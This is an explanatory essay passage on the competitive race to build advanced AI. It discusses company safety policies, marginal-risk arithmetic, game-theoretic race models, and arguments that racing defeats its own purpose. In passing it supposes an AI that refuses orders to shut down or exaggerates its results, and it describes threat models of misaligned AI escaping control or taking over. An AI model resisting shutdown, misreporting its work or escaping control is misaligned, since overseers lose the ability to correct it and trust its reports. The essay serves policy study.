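AI companies had written similar reasoning into their own rules before Amodei's essays. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

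OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees them. In a later document on its compliance with new laws in California and Europe, OpenAI said the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its progress outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, in the wording quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge, and the company promised to match its competitors' safety efforts instead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible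 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, does not restore the pledge in the same form. It relies on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Anthropic's defenders point out that the old policy always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar promises. Critics reply that most readers took the promise to be unconditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He also credits the company with admitting the change rather than quietly breaking the promise.

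### Marginal risk

Both companies' policies make most sense as judgements about marginal risk, which is how much one more system adds to the existing danger. Suppose a rival's model will plan a cyberattack for anyone who asks. If OpenAI's model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can use the rival's instead. The refusal then protects hardly anybody, while OpenAI's honest customers still have to put up with the restrictions.

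This is a good argument about misuse, because an attacker needs only one model that will comply. It is much weaker for loss of control, since each system can go wrong independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that five firms each run one system, and that a system has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control with full safeguards and a 10 per cent chance with reduced safeguards. If *k* firms have reduced their safeguards, the chance that at least one system escapes is 1 − 0.9^*k* × 0.99^(5 − *k*).

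| Firms with reduced safeguards | Chance that at least one system escapes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 13.5% |
| 2 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 28.6% |
| 4 | 35.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% |

The fifth firm can truthfully say that the world already faced a 35 per cent risk and that it added only about 6 points. The second, third and fourth firms could have said much the same. Yet together they have raised the risk from about 5 per cent to 41 per cent. The fish farmers could reason the same way about each extra farm without a filter. If every firm takes the others' behaviour as given, marginal-risk reasoning leads them all back into the trap.

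OpenAI's conditions would prevent some of this. A firm that expected to add six percentage points to the risk of losing control could hardly deny that the increase was meaningful. But a firm that considered six points small compared with an existing risk of 35 percent would pass its own test, and so would the next firm that reasoned the same way. The promise to remain more protective than the competitor slows the decline in safeguards, but firms would still measure their own safeguards against those of the least careful firm.

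Conditional rules also give firms a reason to keep their safeguards. If two firms each promise to keep full safeguards as long as the other does, neither gains much by dropping them, because the other will soon follow. Anthropic's old pledge gave rivals no such incentive, since Anthropic would have paused whatever they did. However, one reckless firm can release everybody from a conditional promise. A law that applied to all five firms would remove that weakness, which is a reason for Amodei to want legislation as well as voluntary standards.

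### How large a lead is enough?

On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should first get further ahead of China, through stricter export controls and measures against distillation, and would then feel more comfortable about pacing. When Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", a goal that doesn't specify when the lead would be large enough to spend on safety.

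Qian thinks the obstacle is largely psychological. Measures of general AI ability have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones, yet people still believe that China is about to win, for reasons that have little to do with the best models. Three concern AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three concern its use (commercial success, the popularity of Chinese models that anyone can download, and the spread of AI through the economy).

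China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China lacks the advanced chips to turn more power into computing. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although some prominent researchers have gone home to China. Laboratories in both countries do their early training on largely the same, mostly Western, internet data, although people credit China's surveillance system with giving it better data. Qian expects that if people keep treating China's electricity, returning researchers and surveillance data as proof that the lead is slipping, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. Sacks, for example, opposed regulation both when he put the lead at six to nine months and when a Chinese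 model topped a leaderboard.

Wanting a margin is reasonable, because tests can miss abilities and a rival can keep its best model secret. But a government can say how large the margin should be. If it believes the lead is between six and twelve months, it could plan on six, keep three in reserve and spend the other three on safety. Amodei's rule limits how much the democracies may slow down but sets no minimum, so a government could follow it for years without slowing down at all. The thresholds and waiting periods in his November essay would set a minimum, and once in law would apply whether or not anyone in Washington felt safe.

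Anthropic also postponed its training run for six weeks without waiting for a larger lead, which suggests that the fear Qian describes can be overcome, at least for that long. The lead may also last longer than people think. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories learn so much from American models that they would slow down too if the Americans did. But legislators would have to pass the law first, and they may refuse if they never feel far enough ahead.

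### Getting ahead in order to slow down

A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival or by speeding up itself, but only slowing the rival adds time for safety. Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous level of capability in 24 months and Chinese companies in 30. If the Americans stop just short of it and wait, nobody gets there for 30 months. If the Americans instead speed up and reach the same point in 18 months, their lead doubles from 6 months to 12, but the Chinese companies still arrive in month 30. If the Chinese companies speed up in response and arrive in month 26, the American lead is 8 months, longer than it was originally, but there are four fewer months for safety work.

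Speeding up does move the wait to a time when researchers have more capable models to study, and Amodei's argument about bacteria implies that those months are more useful. Chip controls would avoid the difficulty if they worked. Delaying the Chinese companies from month 30 to month 36 would add six months without anyone speeding up. Most of the measures Amodei proposed in September are of this kind. But Qian notes that people also see recursive self-improvement, one of the two dangers that persuaded Amodei to slow down, as a way to widen the gap.

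Anthropic faces the same difficulty as a company. Amodei calls its strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. When people take a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He admits that the strategy works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

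Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety, and that its rivals join both. The gains in safety don't justify the race to superintelligence if the best safety practices are still inadequate, as he believes they are. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place, and Amodei concedes that this works to some extent.

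OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators supports Amodei's argument, but a company gives up little of its lead by admitting evaluators. The promise has also weakened in practice. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. It would be stronger evidence if a rival copied Anthropic's six-week postponement.

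In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is uneasy that the proposal comes from Anthropic, which is winning the commercial race and was then preparing to go public. A slowdown could preserve its position. But Amodei wants a law rather than self-regulation, and a capability threshold would first restrict the most advanced company, which for now may well be Anthropic.

A further objection is that chip controls could give the United States some time but would give China no reason to slow down. The New Indian Express applies a model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In one situation the model covers, the leader would like to pause while the follower sprints to catch up. The newspaper thinks Amodei is describing this situation. That situation ends in the model when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, and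 cutting the follower's supply of chips does not end it. By the newspaper's count, Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

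## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Trump, Sacks and Amodei disagree about how fast American companies should go, but all three treat reaching powerful AI first as a victory. Several critics argue instead that a country wins nothing by building an AI it cannot control, and that hurrying makes this outcome more likely.

### Arriving first without winning

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made this argument in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, a 2023 essay for TIME. She wrote that one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared developers to people on thin ice who could all reach something valuable if they stepped carefully. One of them realises that the ice may break if he sprints, but he thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might decide to sprint.

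In Alexander's lake, an owner gains by unplugging his filter whatever the other owners do, but the sprinter on the ice isn't guaranteed to gain by running, because he endangers himself along with everyone else. If Bob is already running, a second runner makes the ice more likely to break.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. In her example, chess champions playing as hard as they can are not in a chess tournament if all the prizes are for draughts. She then imagines rival cities dragging wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so a city can't decide whether to pull in a bigger horse just by seeing another city pull one in.

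Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to excuse imposing large risks on others and giving up on coordination. Both excuses depend on going fast being the best selfish strategy. It might be, if the AI turns out to be beneficial, so her argument shows what the racers have to prove but doesn't refute them.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is more certain. *The Hopium Wars* (2024) attacks the plan for a coalition of democracies to secure the supply chain for powerful AI and gain a clear advantage, even temporarily. Amodei and the research institute RAND call this the "entente" strategy, and Tegmark says others privately call it "crush China". He argues that, whatever one's politics, the strategy damages American security, because if the United States fights China in a race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines".

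An alliance has more chips and researchers than a single country, and perhaps better intentions, but these advantages don't help if none of its members can control the result. Supporters can reply that they would build the system in a sealed laboratory and test it before releasing it. In a later post, Tegmark calls this camp's position "Race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable, so their own side had better build it. He disagrees with them mostly about whether it can be done safely.

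These arguments most weaken the strong form of the multipolar trap argument, which assumes that nobody controls the AI. Someone could still prefer that future to living under a rival's government, but their side would not have won the race.

### What a decisive advantage would bring with it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant the racers two assumptions and work out what else would follow. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are well informed, act rationally and put their own survival first.

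Superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage only if it increased military power in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep pace with gradual gains. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy American cities is not at America's mercy. "The Manhattan Trap" argues that, on these assumptions, a country would have to survive three dangers to win: a war, the loss of control over its own AI, and the damage that success would do to its political system.

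War is a danger because a rational China would see a US project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with an all-out nuclear strike. On this argument, there are three ways war might be avoided. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might try to keep its project secret, but spies could follow its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Or China might hold back because it believed it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

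This is a problem for Aschenbrenner and Amodei, because on the paper's assumptions the comfortable American lead they want would give China a reason to attack. Spying doesn't solve the problem, because the lead shrinks if China can steal American models, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

Even if China isn't yet taking the AI race seriously, the US government might want to race so that it gets too far ahead for China to catch up later. But it would have to do so quietly, and American politicians have been announcing the race for years.

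Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that China would strike. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. But in 1962, 17 years after winning the race to the atomic bomb, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the chance of war during that crisis at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025).

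Rendall and his co-authors add a danger that would exist even if superintelligence didn't deliver the power expected of it. Because inspectors can't count AI capability as they can missiles, two governments may each believe they would win a war. Even a mistaken fear that the other side could destroy its nuclear weapons might make a government quick to fire in a crisis. They also worry that a race would push governments to let AI make nuclear decisions, and would make a crisis over Taiwan, the source of many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

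The second danger in *The Manhattan Trap*, and the most important for misaligned AI, is that the system's makers could lose control of it. By assumption, the system could overpower a superpower's armed forces, so it could also overpower their own country's forces. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they think a decisive advantage makes it more likely. To be decisive, the system would have to outclass every other advanced AI as well as every army, which suggests that its abilities had grown extremely fast. Methods that controlled earlier versions might then fail, and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

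The point about severity is very strong because it follows from what racers themselves say about the prize. The point about likelihood is less certain, because fast growth leaves less time for safety research, but a capable AI might also speed that research up.

Finally, even if the United States avoided a war and built a superintelligence that obeys, the few people giving it orders would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as well as over China. They could stage a coup without relying on soldiers, who might refuse their orders. Katzke and Futerman therefore want a superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. They doubt that a hurried, secret project would build one that does, or that any institution could hold such power in check.

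This third danger is an argument against premise 5, that a rival's victory would be worse than the risks of one's own. It is not an argument against tolerating misbehaviour, because the danger grows as AI becomes more obedient. If an American victory might also end American democracy, the difference between the two outcomes is smaller than racers suppose, though most Americans would presumably still prefer the risk from their own government.

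### When mutual restraint is the better bet

Given these dangers, *The Manhattan Trap* models the race as a stag hunt. In its illustrative figures, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, racing together is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. On those figures, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to hold back. The paper argues that intelligence agencies could spot a superintelligence project because it would need the very largest data centres, but it concedes that cheaper or more dispersed training would make this harder.

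The argument is a serious problem for the middle form when the AI system could decide who dominates the world. A government that keeps using such a system after it starts to disobey risks its own survival. The argument has little force against the weak form, because few people expect a hastily tested logistics program to overpower an army. Sacks could accept the whole paper and still want American companies to stay six months ahead. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

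### The racers' payoffs, revised

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, starts with a payoff table that they attribute to people who favour racing, then revises it three times. Each row below shows what one country gets, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
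| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision lowers the value of a race that both sides join. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A misaligned AI could take over. People could use an obedient AI to seize power. A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. A series of smaller shocks could bring down institutions that would have survived any one of them. Finally, people could hand over one task after another to well-behaved AI systems until humans no longer controlled anything important.

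If each of these independently had a 3 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 14 per cent. Better alignment would directly remove only the first. The others also need treaties, laws and new habits, which take time that a race doesn't allow.

On alignment, racers can use Amodei's point that advanced models teach researchers more than primitive ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that hurrying shortens the time available with each model. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use its help, before the next one replaces it. A race also makes safety tests less useful, because a developer who believes they can't stop will build the next model even if a test shows that it would be dangerous.

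The second revision concerns the prize for winning the race. The authors suggest that a country with level 30 AI might dominate one with level 15 AI, but not one with level 29. To gain a large enough lead, a country would have to prevent theft and sabotage, which current security at AI companies cannot do. Recursive self-improvement might create such a lead, but the leader would benefit only if it kept control of the resulting AI, and such rapid improvement makes control harder.

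These two revisions are not enough to make restraint the better choice. In the third row, a country that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back (3 either way), and better if its rival races (1 rather than 0). Only the last revision, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, produces a stag hunt, in which a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

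So the conclusion depends on how much governments could gain by cooperating. The paper describes cooperation as shared safety research, agreed tests and enforceable limits, with inspections and sanctions to deter cheating. It also considers a regime in which each side threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This might buy time, but it could also lead to missile strikes on data centres, and the paper neither endorses nor rejects it. The paper's table counts the dangers only when both sides race. The case would be stronger if the table also gave a lower value to racing alone, since a country with no competitor can still lose control of its AI.

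### Does racing make the rival race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think this situation is unrealistic. A country that races persuades its rival that it too must race to avoid being dominated, and that mutual restraint is hopeless.

In 2025 they did not think the two countries were racing to AGI. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view in October 2026. They write that China is not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. And Washington has not been consistent, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

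Chinese laboratories compete with American ones, as Kimi K3 showed, but competing for customers is different from a national sprint to superintelligence. The evidence is limited because public statements would not reveal a secret programme, but it still puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that China will race no matter what the United States does.

If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, premise 4 fails, and so does the middle form, because the rival might wait. The weak form is also weaker than it looks, because Chinese planners read statements like Hegseth's "speed wins". The strong form survives because it compares two outcomes and involves no prediction about what China will do.

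### The lead as a safety fund

Rendall and colleagues add to the earlier papers mainly by answering Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. They point out that a country that starts a race may lose it, and its rival would then reach superintelligence sooner than it would have without the race.

Even if the United States gets ahead, several other things have to go well. China must not attack during the race. The United States must then use its superiority to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. American leaders must not use the same superiority against their own citizens, and they must want to use the lead to work on safety. The authors judge that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

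This last objection is about one government and could stop applying under a different president, but the others would remain. They apply less to Amodei, who wants outside evaluators and legal thresholds so that safety doesn't depend on the leaders' good intentions, but he too has to explain why China would do nothing while it fell behind.

A country might also reduce the danger on its own by publishing what it learns about alignment, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. A supporter of racing might point out that fixing ordinary faults would make a Chinese AI a more useful weapon, but anyone who fears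 an AI that escapes everyone's control should want China to prevent that.

### No finishing line

The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, that there is nothing to win, whereas Katzke and Futerman assume that the prize is enormous. The space race ended when Americans walked on the Moon, but Arbel and Tokson see no equivalent moment for AI, because each side keeps adding capabilities and the other keeps copying them. They argue that a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, crippling that rival's research for good or threatening it with annihilation. They say politicians should admit it if that is what they mean by winning.

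A leading AI company that goes faster may only make its rivals faster too, because AI consists largely of ideas and software, which spread quickly. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

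Arbel and Tokson acknowledge the counterexamples of stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, in which a few countries have kept their lead for decades. They think AI is different because those industries depend on factories, huge investments and practical knowledge that is hard to write down. But AI also depends on chips, and they agree that chips, data centres and power stations are the most likely source of a lasting advantage.

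Recursive self-improvement is the racers' best answer. If Aschenbrenner is right that AI could make a decade of progress in about a year, a rival six months behind would be five years behind at the normal rate of progress. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, and the rival to catch up once its own AI starts improving itself. Nobody knows yet who is right. But if the gap is temporary, the leader has to use it while it lasts, which again raises the question of what the leader would do to its rival in those months.

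Their argument weakens premise 2 and is also the strongest objection to the weak form. If a lost lead can be recovered, Hegseth has to compare the benefit of fielding a system a month earlier with the harm from the faults that a month of testing would have found, as regulators do for medicines and cars. The comparison would sometimes still favor speed. Their objection is only to treating an American lead, which they agree is worth having, as a reason to skip the comparison.

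The two criticisms can't both be fully right, since one assumes a decisive advantage and the other denies it, but together they leave the racers in a difficult position. If superintelligence would make its owner dominant, rivals have a reason to attack and a loss of control would be fatal. Otherwise, a country can come second and recover. A defender of racing has to argue for an advantage large enough to justify serious risks but too small to frighten China into war. A year of superiority in cyberattack or a better economy might qualify, but neither would justify using a system that its makers could not correct.

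### Who gains from the China threat?

Some critics think talk of an AI race is largely a sales pitch. Werner (2024) observes in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that the leading laboratories first promised to benefit all of humanity, then over about two years began to describe AI as a contest that one country must lose. She argues that this change helped them win government support and gave China a reason to race.

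*The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an autumn 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls the China threat a "performative manipulation" that executives and officials use to sell an unpopular technology. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their area. Kevin O'Leary, a businessman who wants to build a very large data centre in Utah despite local opposition, told CNN viewers that they should stop building them if they wanted China to take over. Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, answered worries about surveillance by saying that Americans would have far fewer rights if their country fell behind.

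Lobbyists have used the threat in the same way. Arbel and Tokson quote the leader of a technology trade group who called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has used the race to argue against rules on copyrighted material, which have little to do with national survival.

All this shows that the threat is useful to companies, but it doesn't prove that they are being dishonest about it. A poll about data centres is not evidence of what O'Leary believes. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, doesn't own a data centre company, and he has also warned that America would fall behind "everywhere" if it fell behind China on AI. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it would sell more chips if Washington worried less about China. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who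 concluded that people linked to the United States had created and spread almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They compare this with earlier arms races in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated a foreign threat, but add that some of the people promoting the story probably believe it.

The charge of self-interest refutes none of the three forms of the argument, because an argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it. But it is a reason to discount that person's testimony. When an executive says that China will never slow down, a listener should look for evidence from someone who would not lose money if the United States slowed down.

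### A partly obedient AI might still win

Defenders of racing object that Grace's wooden horse analogy is too simple, because the horse holds either treasure or soldiers, while real misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that sometimes exaggerates its results or ignores a formatting rule can still design a better missile, and armies have won wars with equipment that often broke down. On this view, a country could reach superintelligence with a mostly obedient system, win, and correct the remaining faults afterwards.

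This is a good defence of the weak form, and of the middle form while the faults are minor. For powerful systems, though, which orders an AI disobeys matters more than how many. Suppose a system carries out 99 orders in every 100. If the failures are random, its operators can check the work and repeat the order. If it always refuses the order to shut down, nobody controls it, even though it obeys just as often. Judging how far current systems fit either description requires evidence about how they misbehave.

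Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that compares the level of capability a developer can handle safely with the level it has reached. Imperfect alignment is tolerable as long as the developer stays below the safe level, and the developer has to be able to stop when it is about to exceed that level. A partly obedient AI is therefore a reasonable bet for a country that would stop in time. But the multipolar trap argument is a reason not to stop, and that reason would be strongest when the race was closest.

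The racers' other main reply is that the critics assume a high chance of losing control. An example in *The Manhattan Trap* supports this reply. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control would go ahead, because it would be accepting a 10 per cent risk to avoid a 20 per cent one.

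The sums are right, but they depend on the chance of a Chinese superintelligence staying at 20 per cent. If an agreement with inspections cut it to 5 per cent, holding back would be the safer choice by the same reasoning. The sums also depend on the two outcomes being equally bad. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. People who said "better dead than Red" in the Cold War took the opposite view, and anyone who agrees with them has a reason to race even at worse odds.

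Nobody can say with confidence whether the 10 per cent in the example is too high or too low. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. An AI can seek power without getting it, so the figure does not estimate the chance that people lose control. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to humanity's survival or that it poses none. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at one in a thousand can reasonably dismiss much of what Grace and Tegmark say, though the risk of war and the danger to democracy would remain.

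## What models and experiments show about racing

In the critics' payoff tables, each country either races or holds back. In practice, a developer decides how much care to take, depending on how far ahead it is and how much it would mind losing. Researchers have built mathematical models of how these quantities are related, and in two recent experiments people and language models played out a simplified race.

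### How a hostile follower makes the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out an early model that later work still builds on or disputes. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Choosing a lower safety level therefore helps a team to win, but makes its victory more likely to end in disaster.

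Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader's capability is greater by *D*, and the leader has chosen safety level *s*. The follower can overtake only by setting its own safety just below *s* − *D*. If it does, it can expect a payoff of about *s* − *D*, the chance that its riskier AI works. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore stays behind as long as

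*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. If the enmity is only 0.3, the leader can maintain complete safety. The teams are just as capable in both cases, so the difference in risk comes only from their hostility.

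In the hostile case, if the leader took full precautions, the follower would get 0.4 by staying behind and almost 0.7 by overtaking. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.5 to make overtaking unattractive, and then it can expect 0.5 and the follower 0.2. If someone could force both teams to take full precautions, the leader would get 1 and the follower 0.4, twice as much each. Alexander's fish farmers face the same predicament, and enforcement is again the remedy.

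The formula supports Amodei's wish for a larger lead, because doubling the gap doubles the leader's safety until it reaches 1. Halving the enmity has the same effect. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but in the derivation only the follower's matters. If the United States is ahead, how careful it can be depends on how much China would mind an American victory. Chip controls that widened the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 would leave the leader's safety at 0.5 if they also raised China's enmity from 0.6 to 0.8.

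### More competitors and more information

The danger also depends on how many teams are racing and what they know about each other. The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated with the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* for teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2. Differences in capability can therefore be up to twice the most a team could gain by abandoning safety.

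| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Every case in the table is more dangerous with five teams than with two. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result from a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. In the older model, however, extra teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and differ widely in ability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

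More surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. When everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its safety precautions sharply.

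This complicates the case for inspections, since inspectors would reveal how close the race is. But the figures are averages over every possible gap, and a leader who learned that its gap was large could relax. The model also leaves out agreements, which need inspections to work. The paper acknowledges that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

Finally, a race is safer when cutting corners gains little speed. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and full information, the chance of disaster is 83 per cent if capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, and 23 per cent if they range from 0 to 4. The time needed to fix misalignment (premise 3 of the multipolar trap argument) therefore affects the danger of the race as well as the case for joining it. Research that shortened this time would reduce the pressure on every team to cut corners, even if the teams stayed just as hostile.

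### When the loser shares the disaster

A company that lets a rival launch a risky product first gets some protection, because the rival bears the loss if the product fails. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a race to AGI removes this reason to wait, since an AI that escaped control would ruin the follower too.

As an invented example, suppose launching an AGI costs 10 and has an 80 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, the first country to launch wins a prize of 100 and its rival gets nothing. If it fails, the result is a disaster for both. The table shows a country's expected payoff if each loses 500 or 5,000 in the disaster.

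| | Disaster costs 500 | Disaster costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It launches first | −30 | −930 |
| Its rival launches first | −100 | −1,000 |
| Nobody launches | 0 | 0 |

Launching first scores 70 more than following in both columns. The expected loss from the disaster, 100 in one column and 1,000 in the other, is the same whichever country launches, so it doesn't affect the difference between the first two rows. Making the disaster ten times worse therefore gives neither country more reason to let the other go first.

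Both countries would still prefer that nobody launched. Tan calls this a "suicide region", where a country expects launching to leave it worse off than no launch, but launches anyway because following its rival would be worse. The region grows as the disaster gets worse. If a disaster causes a loss of 500, launching is better than no launch only for a prize above 137.5, but fear of its rival will make a country rush to launch for any prize above 12.5. If the loss is 5,000, the first threshold rises to about 1,260 and the second stays at 12.5.

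Under nuclear deterrence, a government that doesn't attack can usually expect peace, so the more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In Tan's race, by contrast, waiting lets the rival launch its AI and leaves the danger unchanged.

A country that thinks its rival is careless has even more reason to hurry. If a disaster means a loss of 500, and the country gives itself an 80 per cent chance of success and its rival 70 per cent, launching first is better by 120 instead of 70. Tan calls the extra 50 the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people who fear AI most may have the strongest motive to build it first. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. When two rivals each believe they are the safer one, both speed up, even though at least one of them is wrong.

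### Can a bigger disaster slow the race?

Tan's result depends on what happens while a country waits. In the model, the chance of success rises with the time spent on safety research, but the calculation compares launching now with a rival launching now. If the rival would instead launch a year later, with a 90 per cent chance of success, waiting would make the world safer, and the size of the disaster would again affect which choice is better. With a disaster loss of 500, launching first is slightly better, at −30 against −50 for waiting. With a loss of 5,000, launching first is much worse, at −930 against −500.

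Tan acknowledges this assumption. The model describes a race that has already begun, in which the rival accelerates by default. By contrast, in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, two players decide whether to start racing, and mutual restraint is stable if they would lose more from misalignment than they could gain by moving first. Which model applies depends on whether the rival can still be persuaded to wait.

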